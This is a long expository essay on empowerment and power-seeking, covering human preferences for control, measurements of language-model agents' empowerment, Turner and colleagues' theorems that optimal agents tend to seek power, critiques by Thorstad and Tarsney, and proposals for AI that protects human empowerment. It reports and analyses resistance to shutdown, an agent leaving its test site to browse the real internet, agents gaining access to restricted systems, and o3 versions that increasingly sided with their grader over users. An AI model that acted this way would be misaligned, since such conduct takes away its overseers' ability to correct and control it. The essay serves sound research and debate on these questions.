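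The comparison between the two groups has weaknesses. The researchers did not assign people to use drugs or to stop, so the groups may have differed beforehand. In separate analyses for each substance, the groups' preference for control differed significantly only for stimulants such as cocaine. Giovanni and Liljeholm also fitted a mathematical model to the choices and found no significant difference in the value the two groups placed on control.

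Even the recovering users may not have preferred control for its own sake. They knew that the colours' values would change unpredictably, and control is normally useful then because it lets a person switch to whatever is worth most. Giovanni and Liljeholm think people developed a taste for control for this reason, since what people want changes all the time. Food, for example, is worth more to someone who is hungry. Players made only 48 choices of room, spread over 24 kinds of choice, so they had little chance to learn that control gave them no advantage here, and they may have been following a rule that works well in the rest of life.

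*Sensitivity to the Instrumental Value of Choice Increases Across Development* separates a liking for choice from an understanding of its usefulness. In an experiment with 92 people aged 10 to 25 and a replication with 150 aged 8 to 25, participants chose for themselves more often when choosing brought larger rewards, but also more often than the rewards justified. This liking for choice was about the same at every age, while sensitivity to the rewards grew from childhood to early adulthood. This is good evidence that people value choice partly for its own sake and partly for what it gets them, and that they learn to use it better as they grow up. The liking for choice need not be innate, however, because even an eight-year-old has had years to learn that choosing is usually worthwhile.

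Liking choice is also different from liking empowerment. If the outcome doesn't depend on what someone picks, the choice gives no empowerment, but people still respond to it. Participants in *Autonomy in learning* (2026) remembered objects better when they could choose, even when their choices poorly predicted which object they would get. The experiment measured memory, not preference, and memory may improve simply because people pay more attention when they are choosing. But if people like making choices that don't affect the outcome, a theory based on channel capacity can't fully explain what they like.

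Younger children have had less time to learn what control is good for. In *Are two-year-olds intrinsically motivated to explore their own competence?*, Fascendini, Zhao and Vélez tested 49 two-year-olds with pairs of toys, such as a lock with a key and a set of pompoms to move with a spoon. The child used one toy without help, taking turns with a parent. The parent guided the child's hand with the other toy, so it was unclear whether the child could use it unaided. When the children could then play with both toys by themselves, they went first to the one they had used with help in 62 per cent of trials.

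Fascendini and colleagues suggest that the toddlers wanted to find out what they could do, but the toy may also have been more interesting because they had not yet had it to themselves. In a pilot test with eleven other children, the preference was stronger for difficult toys than for easy ones, as one would expect if the toddlers were testing their own ability. Even so, wanting to find out what one can do is curiosity about one's own empowerment rather than a desire for more of it. A toddler who wanted only more options would have no reason to prefer a toy they might not be able to work.

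Curiosity and control may be hard to separate in children because each helps the other. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, argue that learning what causes what always increases a person's empowerment, and that seeking empowerment reveals causes. A child who finds that a stick moves the things it touches can later use it to fetch a toy that is out of reach. In their experiment, when children and adults had to perform new tasks with a machine, they strongly preferred one whose effects were both varied and controllable. Such a machine was a sensible choice for those tasks, so the result doesn't show that people would want it for its own sake.

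### Language models on the web

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses empowerment as a test of ability. It proposes that AI agents with more influence over what happens next will also do better at a wide range of tasks. If so, researchers could compare agents without writing and scoring a separate test for every skill. The paper measures effective empowerment, which is based on what an agent does instead of the best it could do.

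The difficulty is that the agents read and write text, and many different sentences can describe the same situation. Song and colleagues' method, called EELMA, works in four steps:

1. Record what an agent reads and does over many runs.
2. Use a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Train a network to pick out what the agent really read some steps later from among texts taken from other runs. The network does this once knowing only the present text, and once knowing the agent's action as well.
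4. Calculate how much the action helped, on average.

The result approximates the average of

log₂ [P(later text | present text, action) / P(later text | present text)].

A step contributes 1 bit if knowing the action makes the next page twice as likely, and nothing if the action makes no difference. In two puzzles simple enough to calculate empowerment exactly, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, the estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order. Agents that reasoned in words before acting had more empowerment and earned more reward. On the grid, removing the instruction to reason lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

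Song and colleagues then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on copies of real websites, with tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment was strongly correlated with reward (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). On the fourth, an online shop, there was no relation, perhaps because the agents could find the right pages but had trouble reasoning about the prices. Across all four sites the correlation was a modest 0.39, but for measures based only on how varied an agent's behaviour was, it was at most 0.16.

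The exceptions show that an agent can have a lot of influence and still perform poorly. In about 40 per cent of its runs on a copy of Reddit, one model left the test site and browsed the real internet, which gave it high empowerment and poor results. In a test of customer service for a shop, the smallest models invented commands that didn't exist, and the method counted the many different error messages they got back as influence. Song and colleagues point out that one good job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several bad ones.

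Every agent had a task, and an agent that is good at its task takes actions with predictable effects. Where the method worked well, empowerment was a by-product of this competence, though it resulted from confusion in cases where the method failed. These results are therefore not evidence that the models had influence as a goal.

The measure may still help detect when an agent gains power. In one experiment, agents had to find a username and password on another page before they could manage an online shop. When GPT-4o could remember its previous step, it logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. (Estimates of mutual information can fall below zero even though the true value is never negative.) Song and colleagues suggest that developers could use jumps in estimated empowerment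 to detect agents gaining access to restricted systems, without listing every dangerous action in advance. A jump would not show the agent's motive, since the agents in this experiment logged in only to do their assigned tasks.

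## Why optimal agents tend to gain power, and what that says about their goals

The language models in that study had tasks, so their behaviour can't show what agents with other goals would do. The convergence claim covers agents with almost any goal, far too many to test one by one. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) approached the claim mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They took a fixed environment, considered every possible reward function on its states, and worked out what optimal policies would do for most of them. Optimal policies earn as much reward as possible and serve as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

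### Average success over many goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it in a given state, they imagine drawing a reward function at random, finding the highest total reward the agent could get from there, and averaging over many draws. They then make two corrections. They subtract the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change where it already is, and they rescale the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. They write the result in capitals to distinguish it from power in the everyday sense:

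POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for state *s*, V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward available from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a dead end receives the same reward, *R*, at every step. Its discounted total, excluding the first step, is γR/(1 − γ), which the rescaling turns back into *R*. The dead end's POWER is therefore the average value of *R*, or 1/2, while its empowerment is 0 bits. POWER isn't zero because an agent with no choice can still receive reward.

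Suppose a state leads in one step to any of *k* places where the agent can stay for good. An optimal agent goes to the place with the highest reward, so the state's POWER is the average of the highest of *k* random rewards. On average, *k* random numbers divide the range from 0 to 1 into *k* + 1 equal gaps, so the highest averages k/(k + 1). The state's one-step empowerment is log₂ *k*.

| Places the agent can choose | POWER | Empowerment |
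|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 bits |

Each doubling of the number of places an agent can choose among adds one bit to empowerment but less and less to POWER, because an agent with eight choices will usually find one close to the best possible. The slowdown in POWER depends on how rewards are distributed. If each place instead has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is worth 0 otherwise, POWER rises from 0.01 with one place to 0.077 with eight, so an agent that values few places gains proportionally far more from extra options.

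Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can step from one state to another and back, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. Every move on the nine-tile floor is reversible, so when γ is 0.99, the POWER of neighbouring tiles differs by at most 0.01. For a patient agent, big differences in POWER arise only from choices it can't quickly undo, such as letting someone switch it off.

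### Swapping the rewards

Nobody knows the right probabilities for the goals of future AI systems, so a result that held only for uniformly random rewards would be of little use. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by taking any reward function and swapping its rewards among the states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example based on the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills Pac-Man. If the player goes right, the game can end with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values one of these three endings at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0. There are six ways to assign the values:

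| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, and any other three different numbers would give the same count.

The general proof uses the same idea. An agent's options in a state are the different ways it could divide its future time among all the states. State A contains a copy of state B's options if swapping certain pairs of states turns everything the agent could do from B into something it could do from A. The argument then has three steps:

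1. Take any reward function under which the agent would do better starting from B than from A.
2. Swap the rewards between the same pairs of states. From A, the agent can now earn at least as much as it could from B before the swap. From B, it can now earn at most what it could from A before. The new reward function therefore favours A.
3. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours B has its own partner that favours A.

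Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all rearranged versions of a reward function. A can tie with B but never lose. If A also offers something that is best for some goal and has no counterpart in B, A wins some of these votes. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular margin, so "most" can mean a bare majority, and that majority doesn't count goals that are indifferent between A and B.

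With some extra conditions, the theorem also applies to actions. An action that leads to more options is then optimal for most rearrangements of any reward function. Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, but an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward needs to compare only the places or cycles where it could end up. For such agents, Turner and colleagues prove a broader result: most reward functions make it best to avoid any given dead end if the agent could settle in several other places. Because models of a task often represent shutdown as a dead end, Turner and colleagues infer that these agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but the theorems do not cover other agents with their own goals.

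A state with more POWER isn't always the best one to visit. In an example from the paper, an agent that goes north can reach three places where it could settle, while one that goes north-east can reach only two of them. With uniformly random rewards, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern one 2/3. But two-thirds of the time, the agent's favourite place is one of the two it can reach by going north-east, so going north would be a detour.

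### Where the two measures disagree

POWER and empowerment rank states in the same order in the table above, but an appendix by Turner and colleagues describes environments where the rankings differ. One problem with empowerment is its fixed horizon. Suppose an agent can step to either of two places but must return on the next step. Its empowerment is 1 bit for an odd number of steps and 0 for an even number, however long the horizon. Its POWER, with uniformly random rewards, approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

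Empowerment can also fail to measure the value of making separate choices at different times. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms and then moves to one of two gardens, where it stays forever. In one house, the left room leads only to the left garden and the right room only to the right garden, so the agent chooses only once. In another, each room leads to both gardens, so the agent chooses again after the first room. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit in either house at every horizon, because after any number of steps it could be in either of two places. But an agent that likes the left room and the right garden can have both only in the second house. With uniformly random rewards and γ at 0.5, POWER is 0.62 in the first house and 0.67 in the second.

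Turner and colleagues accept that researchers could adjust empowerment to handle such cases, perhaps by measuring the agent's influence over its whole path. Tiomkin and colleagues later made such a change by letting the agent observe a stretch of its path. POWER doesn't need a horizon, but it needs a discount factor and a probability for each reward function. If the only goal with nonzero probability were to stay in a dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER.

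Both measures also credit an agent with things it could do in principle but would never manage to, such as picking the winning lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a version of POWER based on the best policies an agent knows. In their example, an agent could reach five final states, but two of them each require finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are uniformly random and only the final state matters, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. One that has learned to reach the three easy states has 3/4, and one that knows everything has 5/6, so by this measure an agent can gain power just by learning.

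### Agents that are not optimal

No real AI system is perfectly optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to any "retargetable" way of making decisions, meaning one that can be redirected from one set of outcomes to another by changing its settings. The settings might be a reward function or just a number on a dial. Suppose that for every setting that leads to outcome A, there are *n* ways of rearranging the settings that lead to B instead, and that these never produce the same new setting twice. Then among the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A.

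In one example, a dial has six positions and Pac-Man dies only in position 1, so five times as many positions lead to survival as to death. In another, an agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge first chooses among five actions, including going down. If it picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards lead it to choose some other action as lead it to go down. A program that always goes down, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

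This removes the assumption that agents are perfect, but it also makes it harder to take the word "seek" in the paper's title literally. An agent that picks its final state at random satisfies the theorem without wanting anything. It usually ends up on the side with more options because most of the possible final states require Pac-Man to survive.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, since developers want to be able to direct a system to many different tasks. This is plausible, but the theorem relies on a count of settings, which doesn't reflect how likely developers are to choose each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in the earlier paper. They say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't also encourage harmful power-seeking.

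### From what would help to what agents will do

Thorstad believes this gap undermines the use of these theorems in arguments about catastrophe. As his bank-robbery example showed, agents may not pursue what would help them. Arguments for an AI catastrophe need the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He makes three objections to using the theorems to support this claim.

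Thorstad first objects that the theorems address the wrong step of the argument. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it was trying. A defender might reply that keeping options open requires resources, and that humans compete for them. Thorstad answers that an agent can value options without valuing them above everything else. He also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who accepts that intelligent agents may tend to preserve their options but doubts that disempowering humanity would preserve them, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

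Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment in which designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state might be an internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions make entering it at least as good as staying out. Designers could then make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because an intelligent agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, then the number of states does not show what the agent will prefer.

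This objection exposes a weakness in counting states, because the dreams are as alike as von Foerster's toothpastes. Turner and colleagues' method treats every state as something an agent might want, so it counts dreams the same way it counts cities. A defender can count only the differences that agents are likely to care about, but this requires an assumption about the agents' goals, which the theorems were supposed to avoid.

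Thorstad's final objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Someone with those values swapped is possible, but he could not easily have become that person. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, he thinks even moderately good training would teach a superintelligent system that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity.

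This is a convincing reply to the theorems, since they don't model how an agent gets its values. But it doesn't show that training will give AI systems good ones. Thorstad cites a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. A model's answer about an imaginary case is only weak evidence of how it would act with real power, especially if it has learned which answers people approve of.

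### How much power can be compared

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the convergence claim and proves a version of it with weaker assumptions about goals. His agents face a finite series of choices and chance events and maximize the expected value of the final outcome. The power of a position is the set of lotteries the agent can produce from it, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. He calls an agent's goals randomly generated if no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, no range of goals is impossible, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

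If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position expands the set of lotteries in every direction, as having more money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Staying alive roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information fits it too, because an agent can always ignore it.

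Gallow objects that it is trivial to say power is useful if "power" just means the ability to achieve one's ends. Tarsney replies that the results are simple but informative, because they predict that agents will give up other things to gain power. He admits that the results rarely apply exactly, since nearly every real choice closes some options while opening others.

For those choices, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, because it is certain to be satisfied there and has only an 11/12 chance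 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of success is 1/4 instead of 1/9. We therefore can't say which position offers more power without knowing something about how easily the agents are satisfied. POWER can give every state a number only because Turner and colleagues first choose a probability distribution over reward functions.

Tarsney thinks the convergence claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No position is better than absolute power for an agent that cares only about outcomes, so most goals would make near-absolute power tempting unless the agent could already expect a very good result or would have to sacrifice a great deal to try. The claim may predict very little in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking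 power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

Thorstad and Tarsney disagree mainly about how much we can assume about an AI system's values. Tarsney considers agents with an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. He says that if we knew nothing about their values, we should think it equally likely that they would be attracted to it, so the overall tendency towards power might remain. Thorstad argues that we know more than that, because developers choose the training data and capable systems learn from it. Tarsney's position is compatible with this, since he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry us. The theorems therefore support a weak convergence claim, that many goals favour extra options when agents give up little to get them. Whether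 AI systems will seek dangerous amounts of power depends mostly on their training and opportunities.

### Acting alike, then apart

These theorems can't refute the orthogonality thesis, because their proofs rely on a very similar assumption. Turner and colleagues' argument works only if an optimal agent can have any rearrangement of a reward function as its goal. Tarsney likewise allows any outcome to be an agent's favourite. If intelligence ruled out some goals, researchers would have to leave those out of the count, and the result might change.

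Agents with different goals can behave identically for a while. Suppose eight agents each prefer a different one of eight places, and every route to those places passes through the same junction. All eight agents go to the junction, so seeing one arrive there tells an observer nothing about which place it prefers. Its next step reveals the preference, giving the observer log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. An observer who saw only the trips to the junction might conclude that all the agents had the same goal.

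The agents may also disagree about how many options are enough. Suppose an agent does not yet know how much it will like each place. It can double the number of places open to it by spending a step in which it earns nothing. Each step of delay multiplies the value of everything that follows by γ, here 0.92. If rewards are uniformly random, the agent should double three times and then choose among eight places, for an expected value of 0.89 × 0.92³, or 0.69. Stopping at four places gives 0.68 and continuing to sixteen gives 0.67. If each place has only a 1 per cent chance of being worth anything, the agent should continue until it has 256 places. An agent that valued empowerment for its own sake would gain another bit with every doubling, so it would never have a reason to stop and choose.

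The convergence claim can therefore be true of what agents gather even if they differ in how much they gather and what they do with it. An agent whose only goal was to have options would stay at the junction if it could, just as the robot with that goal never left the centre of the nine tiles.

This difference matters for anyone who competes with such an agent. Hibbard's Othello program gained as much from taking a move away from its opponent as from gaining one itself. Tarsney points out that power need not be competitive. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the order. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person can get their choice only if the others can't prevent it. An agent with a modest goal can stop competing once it achieves that goal, but an agent that values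 options for their own sake has a lasting reason to weaken anyone who could take them away. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

### Could the means become an end?

Mill thought that people come to love money because they associate it with what it buys. Something similar could happen to an AI system during reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different behaviours and those that score well are strengthened. The scores are based on what the system does, not directly on why it does it. If keeping options open helps in nearly every task, a system that values options for themselves may score about as well as one that values them only as a means to other goals.

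Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for measuring why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This may be because narrower strategies get less practice as the number of environments grows. If a system practises 1,000 times, spread evenly across ten environments, it can practise a trick that works in only one of them 100 times. With 500 environments, it can practise each such trick only twice, but it can still practise a strategy that works everywhere all 1,000 times.

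*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a separate toy model. Even if a system at first rarely reasons about how to get reward, sufficiently varied training can make this reasoning dominate, though the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it takes. Neither result is specifically about a drive for options, and many harmless skills, such as arithmetic, also work across environments. But keeping options open is a good candidate for a general strategy, so varied training might strengthen it too.

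A trait can also spread without contributing to success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulated system whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. One trait had no effect on reward but tended to occur in high-quality actions, and it became more common during training. When the trait occurred mostly in low-quality actions instead, it became rarer. If no available action displayed the trait, training could not change how common it was. A preference for keeping options open could spread in the same way if it happened to accompany good performance.

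Some evidence from trained systems points in the same direction. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. In environments with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This resembles Mill's account of a miser. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This suggests that pleasing the grader, which began as a by-product of doing tasks well, had become more of a goal in itself.

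However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which feature of o3's training mattered.

Training also tends to discourage a preference for options in a way that it doesn't discourage a preference for reward, because a system usually has to use its options to score well. An agent that gathered tools but never finished the job would do badly at most tasks, so training would discourage the habit. The key collector could develop its preference because collecting keys coincided with opening chests during training. A general preference for options would survive only if training rewarded gathering them much more consistently than it penalized failing to use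 them. That might happen in tasks that end before the agent has to commit to anything, but most useful work requires the agent to commit.

Thorstad gives a different reason for doubt. The key collector was a very simple system, while a language model has been trained on enough text to explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. This makes a crude misunderstanding less likely, but an agent can know that its designers meant something as a means and still want it for itself, as a miser does with money.

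Some AI systems may therefore come to value as an end what they first pursued as a means, although none of these studies found this happening with options in general. If it did happen, the cause would be the system's training, not its intelligence. Two equally capable systems with different training could still differ in whether they valued options for their own sake, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

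## Two proposals to make AI protect human empowerment

An agent that values its own options for their own sake has a lasting reason to take options from others. Two proposals would make this drive benefit people by having AI systems value people's options as well as, or instead of, their own. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Salge and Polani propose that robots preserve the empowerment of the people around them. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, made a much bolder argument in his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, that a superhuman AI system could be safe without learning in detail what people value, as long as it gave them more options.

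### Asimov's laws without words

In 1942 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Salge and Polani think that most people would agree with the spirit of these laws, but that robots can't follow them as written. Lawyers argue over what counts as harm, and Asimov's robots find loopholes. Language models now interpret such rules far better than any robot could when Salge and Polani wrote in 2017, but the rules are no less ambiguous.

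An emergency stop switch is the usual alternative, but stopping a robot in the middle of a vital job can itself hurt someone. Salge and Polani therefore propose that the robot choose its actions to raise three channel capacities:

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose later sensor readings | Law it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | First (protect people) |
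| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Second (obey) |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third (protect itself) |

A dead person has no empowerment and an injured one usually has less, so the first quantity gives the robot a reason to protect people without needing a definition of harm. Salge and Polani don't expect to reproduce Asimov's laws exactly, and they don't offer a complete account of ethical behaviour. Their robot would still have a main job, and the three quantities would guide how it does that job and how it acts in situations nobody had planned for.

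### A laser, a shutdown zone and a mirror

Salge and Polani simulated a person and a robot on a flat floor and mapped how each quantity depended on the robot's position. In one simulation, a laser blocked the person's way, but the robot could stop the beam with its body without being harmed. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in front of the laser.

For example, suppose a person in a corridor one cell wide can step forward, step back or stay put, the horizon is two steps, and a laser is directly in front of them. They can end up in any of three cells, which gives them 1.58 bits of empowerment. If the robot blocks the beam, they can reach five, which gives them 2.32 bits. If they are too far away to pass the laser in two steps, blocking it adds nothing. Likewise, the simulated robot had a reason to block the laser only when the person was close to the laser. It also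 had a reason not to crowd the person, because its body would get in their way.

In another simulation, a safety mechanism switched the robot off whenever it was within a fixed distance of the person. The robot's own empowerment was zero inside this zone and lower just outside it than farther away, because the person might step closer. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would therefore tend to avoid people, especially unpredictable ones. When Salge and Polani gave the robot a better prediction of where the person was heading, it could follow them more closely without losing empowerment.

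Transfer empowerment, by contrast, was higher in a ring around the person, at the edge of the shutdown zone, because there the person could stop the robot by taking a step. The robot's own empowerment began to drop in the same area. Salge and Polani conclude that control over something two agents share is limited, so when one agent gains control, the other loses it. Turner and colleagues inferred from their theorems that most optimal agents would stop people from deactivating them. But a robot that gave enough weight to transfer empowerment would have a reason to stay where a person could switch it off.

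A robot can also raise transfer empowerment by responding reliably to a person. In a third simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them, so the person could influence it from a distance. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn how such a robot reacts and use their own movements as commands.

High transfer empowerment only requires the robot to react consistently. If a person has five possible moves and the robot copies each one, transfer empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A robot that always moved in the opposite direction would score the same, while one that moved at random would score zero. Transfer empowerment therefore measures reliability, which is only part of obedience. People could learn to steer a robot that does the opposite of what they do, but someone who shouts "stop" needs it to stop the first time.

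### Companions in a dungeon

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton used similar quantities in 2016 to control a companion character in a dungeon game. Salge and Polani report that the companion avoided blocking the player's way and killed enemies that were about to kill the player, although nobody had programmed it to do either. It also kept out of the player's line of fire, because its predictions treated every action by the player as equally likely, including shooting an arrow at it. The companion became less inclined to flee when the researchers added a "trust" assumption that the player would never choose an action that left it with no empowerment.

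The companion also did not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it would have had few possible moves. The researchers solved this by adding transfer empowerment from the companion to the player, which rewarded the companion for staying where it could affect what the player sensed. For robots, Salge and Polani prefer transfer empowerment from the person to the robot, because a robot that maximized its influence over a person might take control away from them.

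When two enemies threatened both characters, the companion maximized a weighted sum of the different kinds of empowerment. It first escaped death, then rescued the player, and finally dealt with the enemy that threatened it. This violates the order of Asimov's laws, since the companion let the player take some damage while it saved itself. Salge and Polani think a player might well approve, because the player had more health and keeping a companion was worth losing a little of it.

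### Choices left to the designer

Someone has to decide how much each quantity counts. If human empowerment came strictly first, a robot would destroy itself to increase a person's empowerment by a thousandth of a bit. Some tiny gain is nearly always available, so the other two quantities would almost never matter. Salge and Polani imagine a robot that must either scratch one person slightly or let all the robots on earth be destroyed. Asimov's laws require it to let the robots be destroyed, which seems wrong. A weighted sum of the three quantities avoids this problem, but the weights are arbitrary.

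They suggest solving this by having the robot consider human empowerment over a longer period. People would lose protection and help without robots, so such a robot might protect itself and respond to people in order to preserve their empowerment. The other two quantities would then be short-term stand-ins for human empowerment. None of the simulations tests this conjecture.

A longer horizon is also hard to achieve because the calculations take much longer. Salge and Polani say their method currently suits situations with immediate consequences, such as stopping a bullet or preventing a fall into a pit. It would not capture the value of an environmental law, which restricts people now to prevent damage later. A robot with a horizon of a few seconds would similarly treat a locked medicine cabinet as only an obstacle.

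The robot also has to recognize people and know what they can do and sense. Which human senses the designer models determines which abilities the robot protects. In the simulations on the flat floor, the person sensed only their own location, so a robot using the same model would have no reason to protect their eyesight. A robot that is still learning how people behave may avoid them because it can't yet predict what they will do. Salge and Polani suggest that such robots would need something like the socialization of children and animals.

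The usual calculation of empowerment also leaves out much of what makes a helper useful, because it uses fixed sequences of actions, while people and robots that work together continually respond to each other.

### Cannell's argument

Cannell takes the long horizon as his starting point. His essay is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can, and its argument has four main premises:

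1. Over a long enough period, the best plans for nearly any goal begin by gaining options, such as health, wealth, knowledge and allies.
2. People's long-term goals are complicated and will change, so an AI system that relies on a detailed model of them will make errors that grow over time.
3. A highly capable AI system will need a good way to estimate its own empowerment, and it will have models of other people as well as of itself.
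4. It can apply the same estimate to people as easily as to itself.

Cannell concludes that an AI system can serve people's long-term goals by increasing their options, without knowing what the goals are. A selfish system and an altruistic one could be almost the same program and differ only in whose empowerment they maximized. He finds this encouraging because most technical obstacles to building the altruistic system would also apply to the selfish one.

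Cannell acknowledges that this similarity has a drawback. Both systems would begin by gathering knowledge and resources, so people could not tell them apart by their early behaviour. He proposes testing AI systems in isolated simulated worlds, where they would not have the concept of a computer. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, supports such tests in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), but warns that the same training could produce a safe system in a world without computers and an unsafe one in ours.

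Cannell also redefines empowerment as influence on the state of the world instead of on the senses, because a mirror gives someone a lot of control over what they see and very little over anything else. A calculation based on channel capacity would still include feats people could never manage, such as typing the right string of characters to take billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Cannell wants to include only what a person could realistically work out how to do, but he gives no formula.

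### Do people's drives come from empowerment?

Cannell supports his argument with a strong version of the descriptive claim. He thinks the desires for status, knowledge and even fun derive largely from a drive for empowerment, with sex and altruism as the main exceptions. If he is right, an AI system that increased people's empowerment would give them much of what they already want.

Byrnes thinks evolution gave people many separate drives. An infant can't calculate which actions will leave it with more options as an adult, so it needs simpler drives that usually have this effect, such as a fear of heights. People then learn from experience that things like money are useful. They can also gain options without meaning to. For example, a hot-tempered person's reputation for revenge may discourage others from mistreating them, even though they don't lose their temper for that reason.

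In replies printed in Byrnes's post, Cannell said that infants acquire the drive for status through general learning. He said their parents' beliefs greatly affect what happens to them, so they learn to influence those beliefs the same way they learn to control their limbs. Byrnes later countered that newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is useless to both at that age. Cannell attributed most of the difference to arm shape.

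Cannell's conclusion would not follow even if he were right about this. People could have first wanted friendship as a means and then come to want it for its own sake, as Mill said they do with money. Byrnes imagines an AI system that replaces friendship and trust with automated contracts, because the contracts help people cooperate better. People might then have more options, but they would have lost something they value in itself.

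Cannell replies that evolution maximized something equally simple, the number of surviving descendants, and still produced creatures with varied values. He expects the pursuit of empowerment to do the same. Byrnes answers with Goodhart's law, the principle that a stand-in for a goal tends to stop matching the goal when it is strongly optimized. For example, friendship has usually helped people gain options, but a powerful optimizer would look for the cases in which it doesn't.

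### Saving and spending

Options are useful only if people eventually use them. Byrnes argues that an AI system that always wanted people to have more options later would never want them to use any, whether for a good meal or for a world full of beauty and friendship, and might even try to stop them from wanting to use any.

Cannell's reply depends on his first premise, which he expresses as a limit. Let *V(w)* be the value to a person of a state of the world, *w*, and *P(w)* the person's power in it. Cannell claims that as the person becomes more patient (as the discount factor γ approaches 1), the plan that maximizes Σ γᵗP(wₜ) becomes equivalent to the plan that maximizes Σ γᵗV(wₜ).

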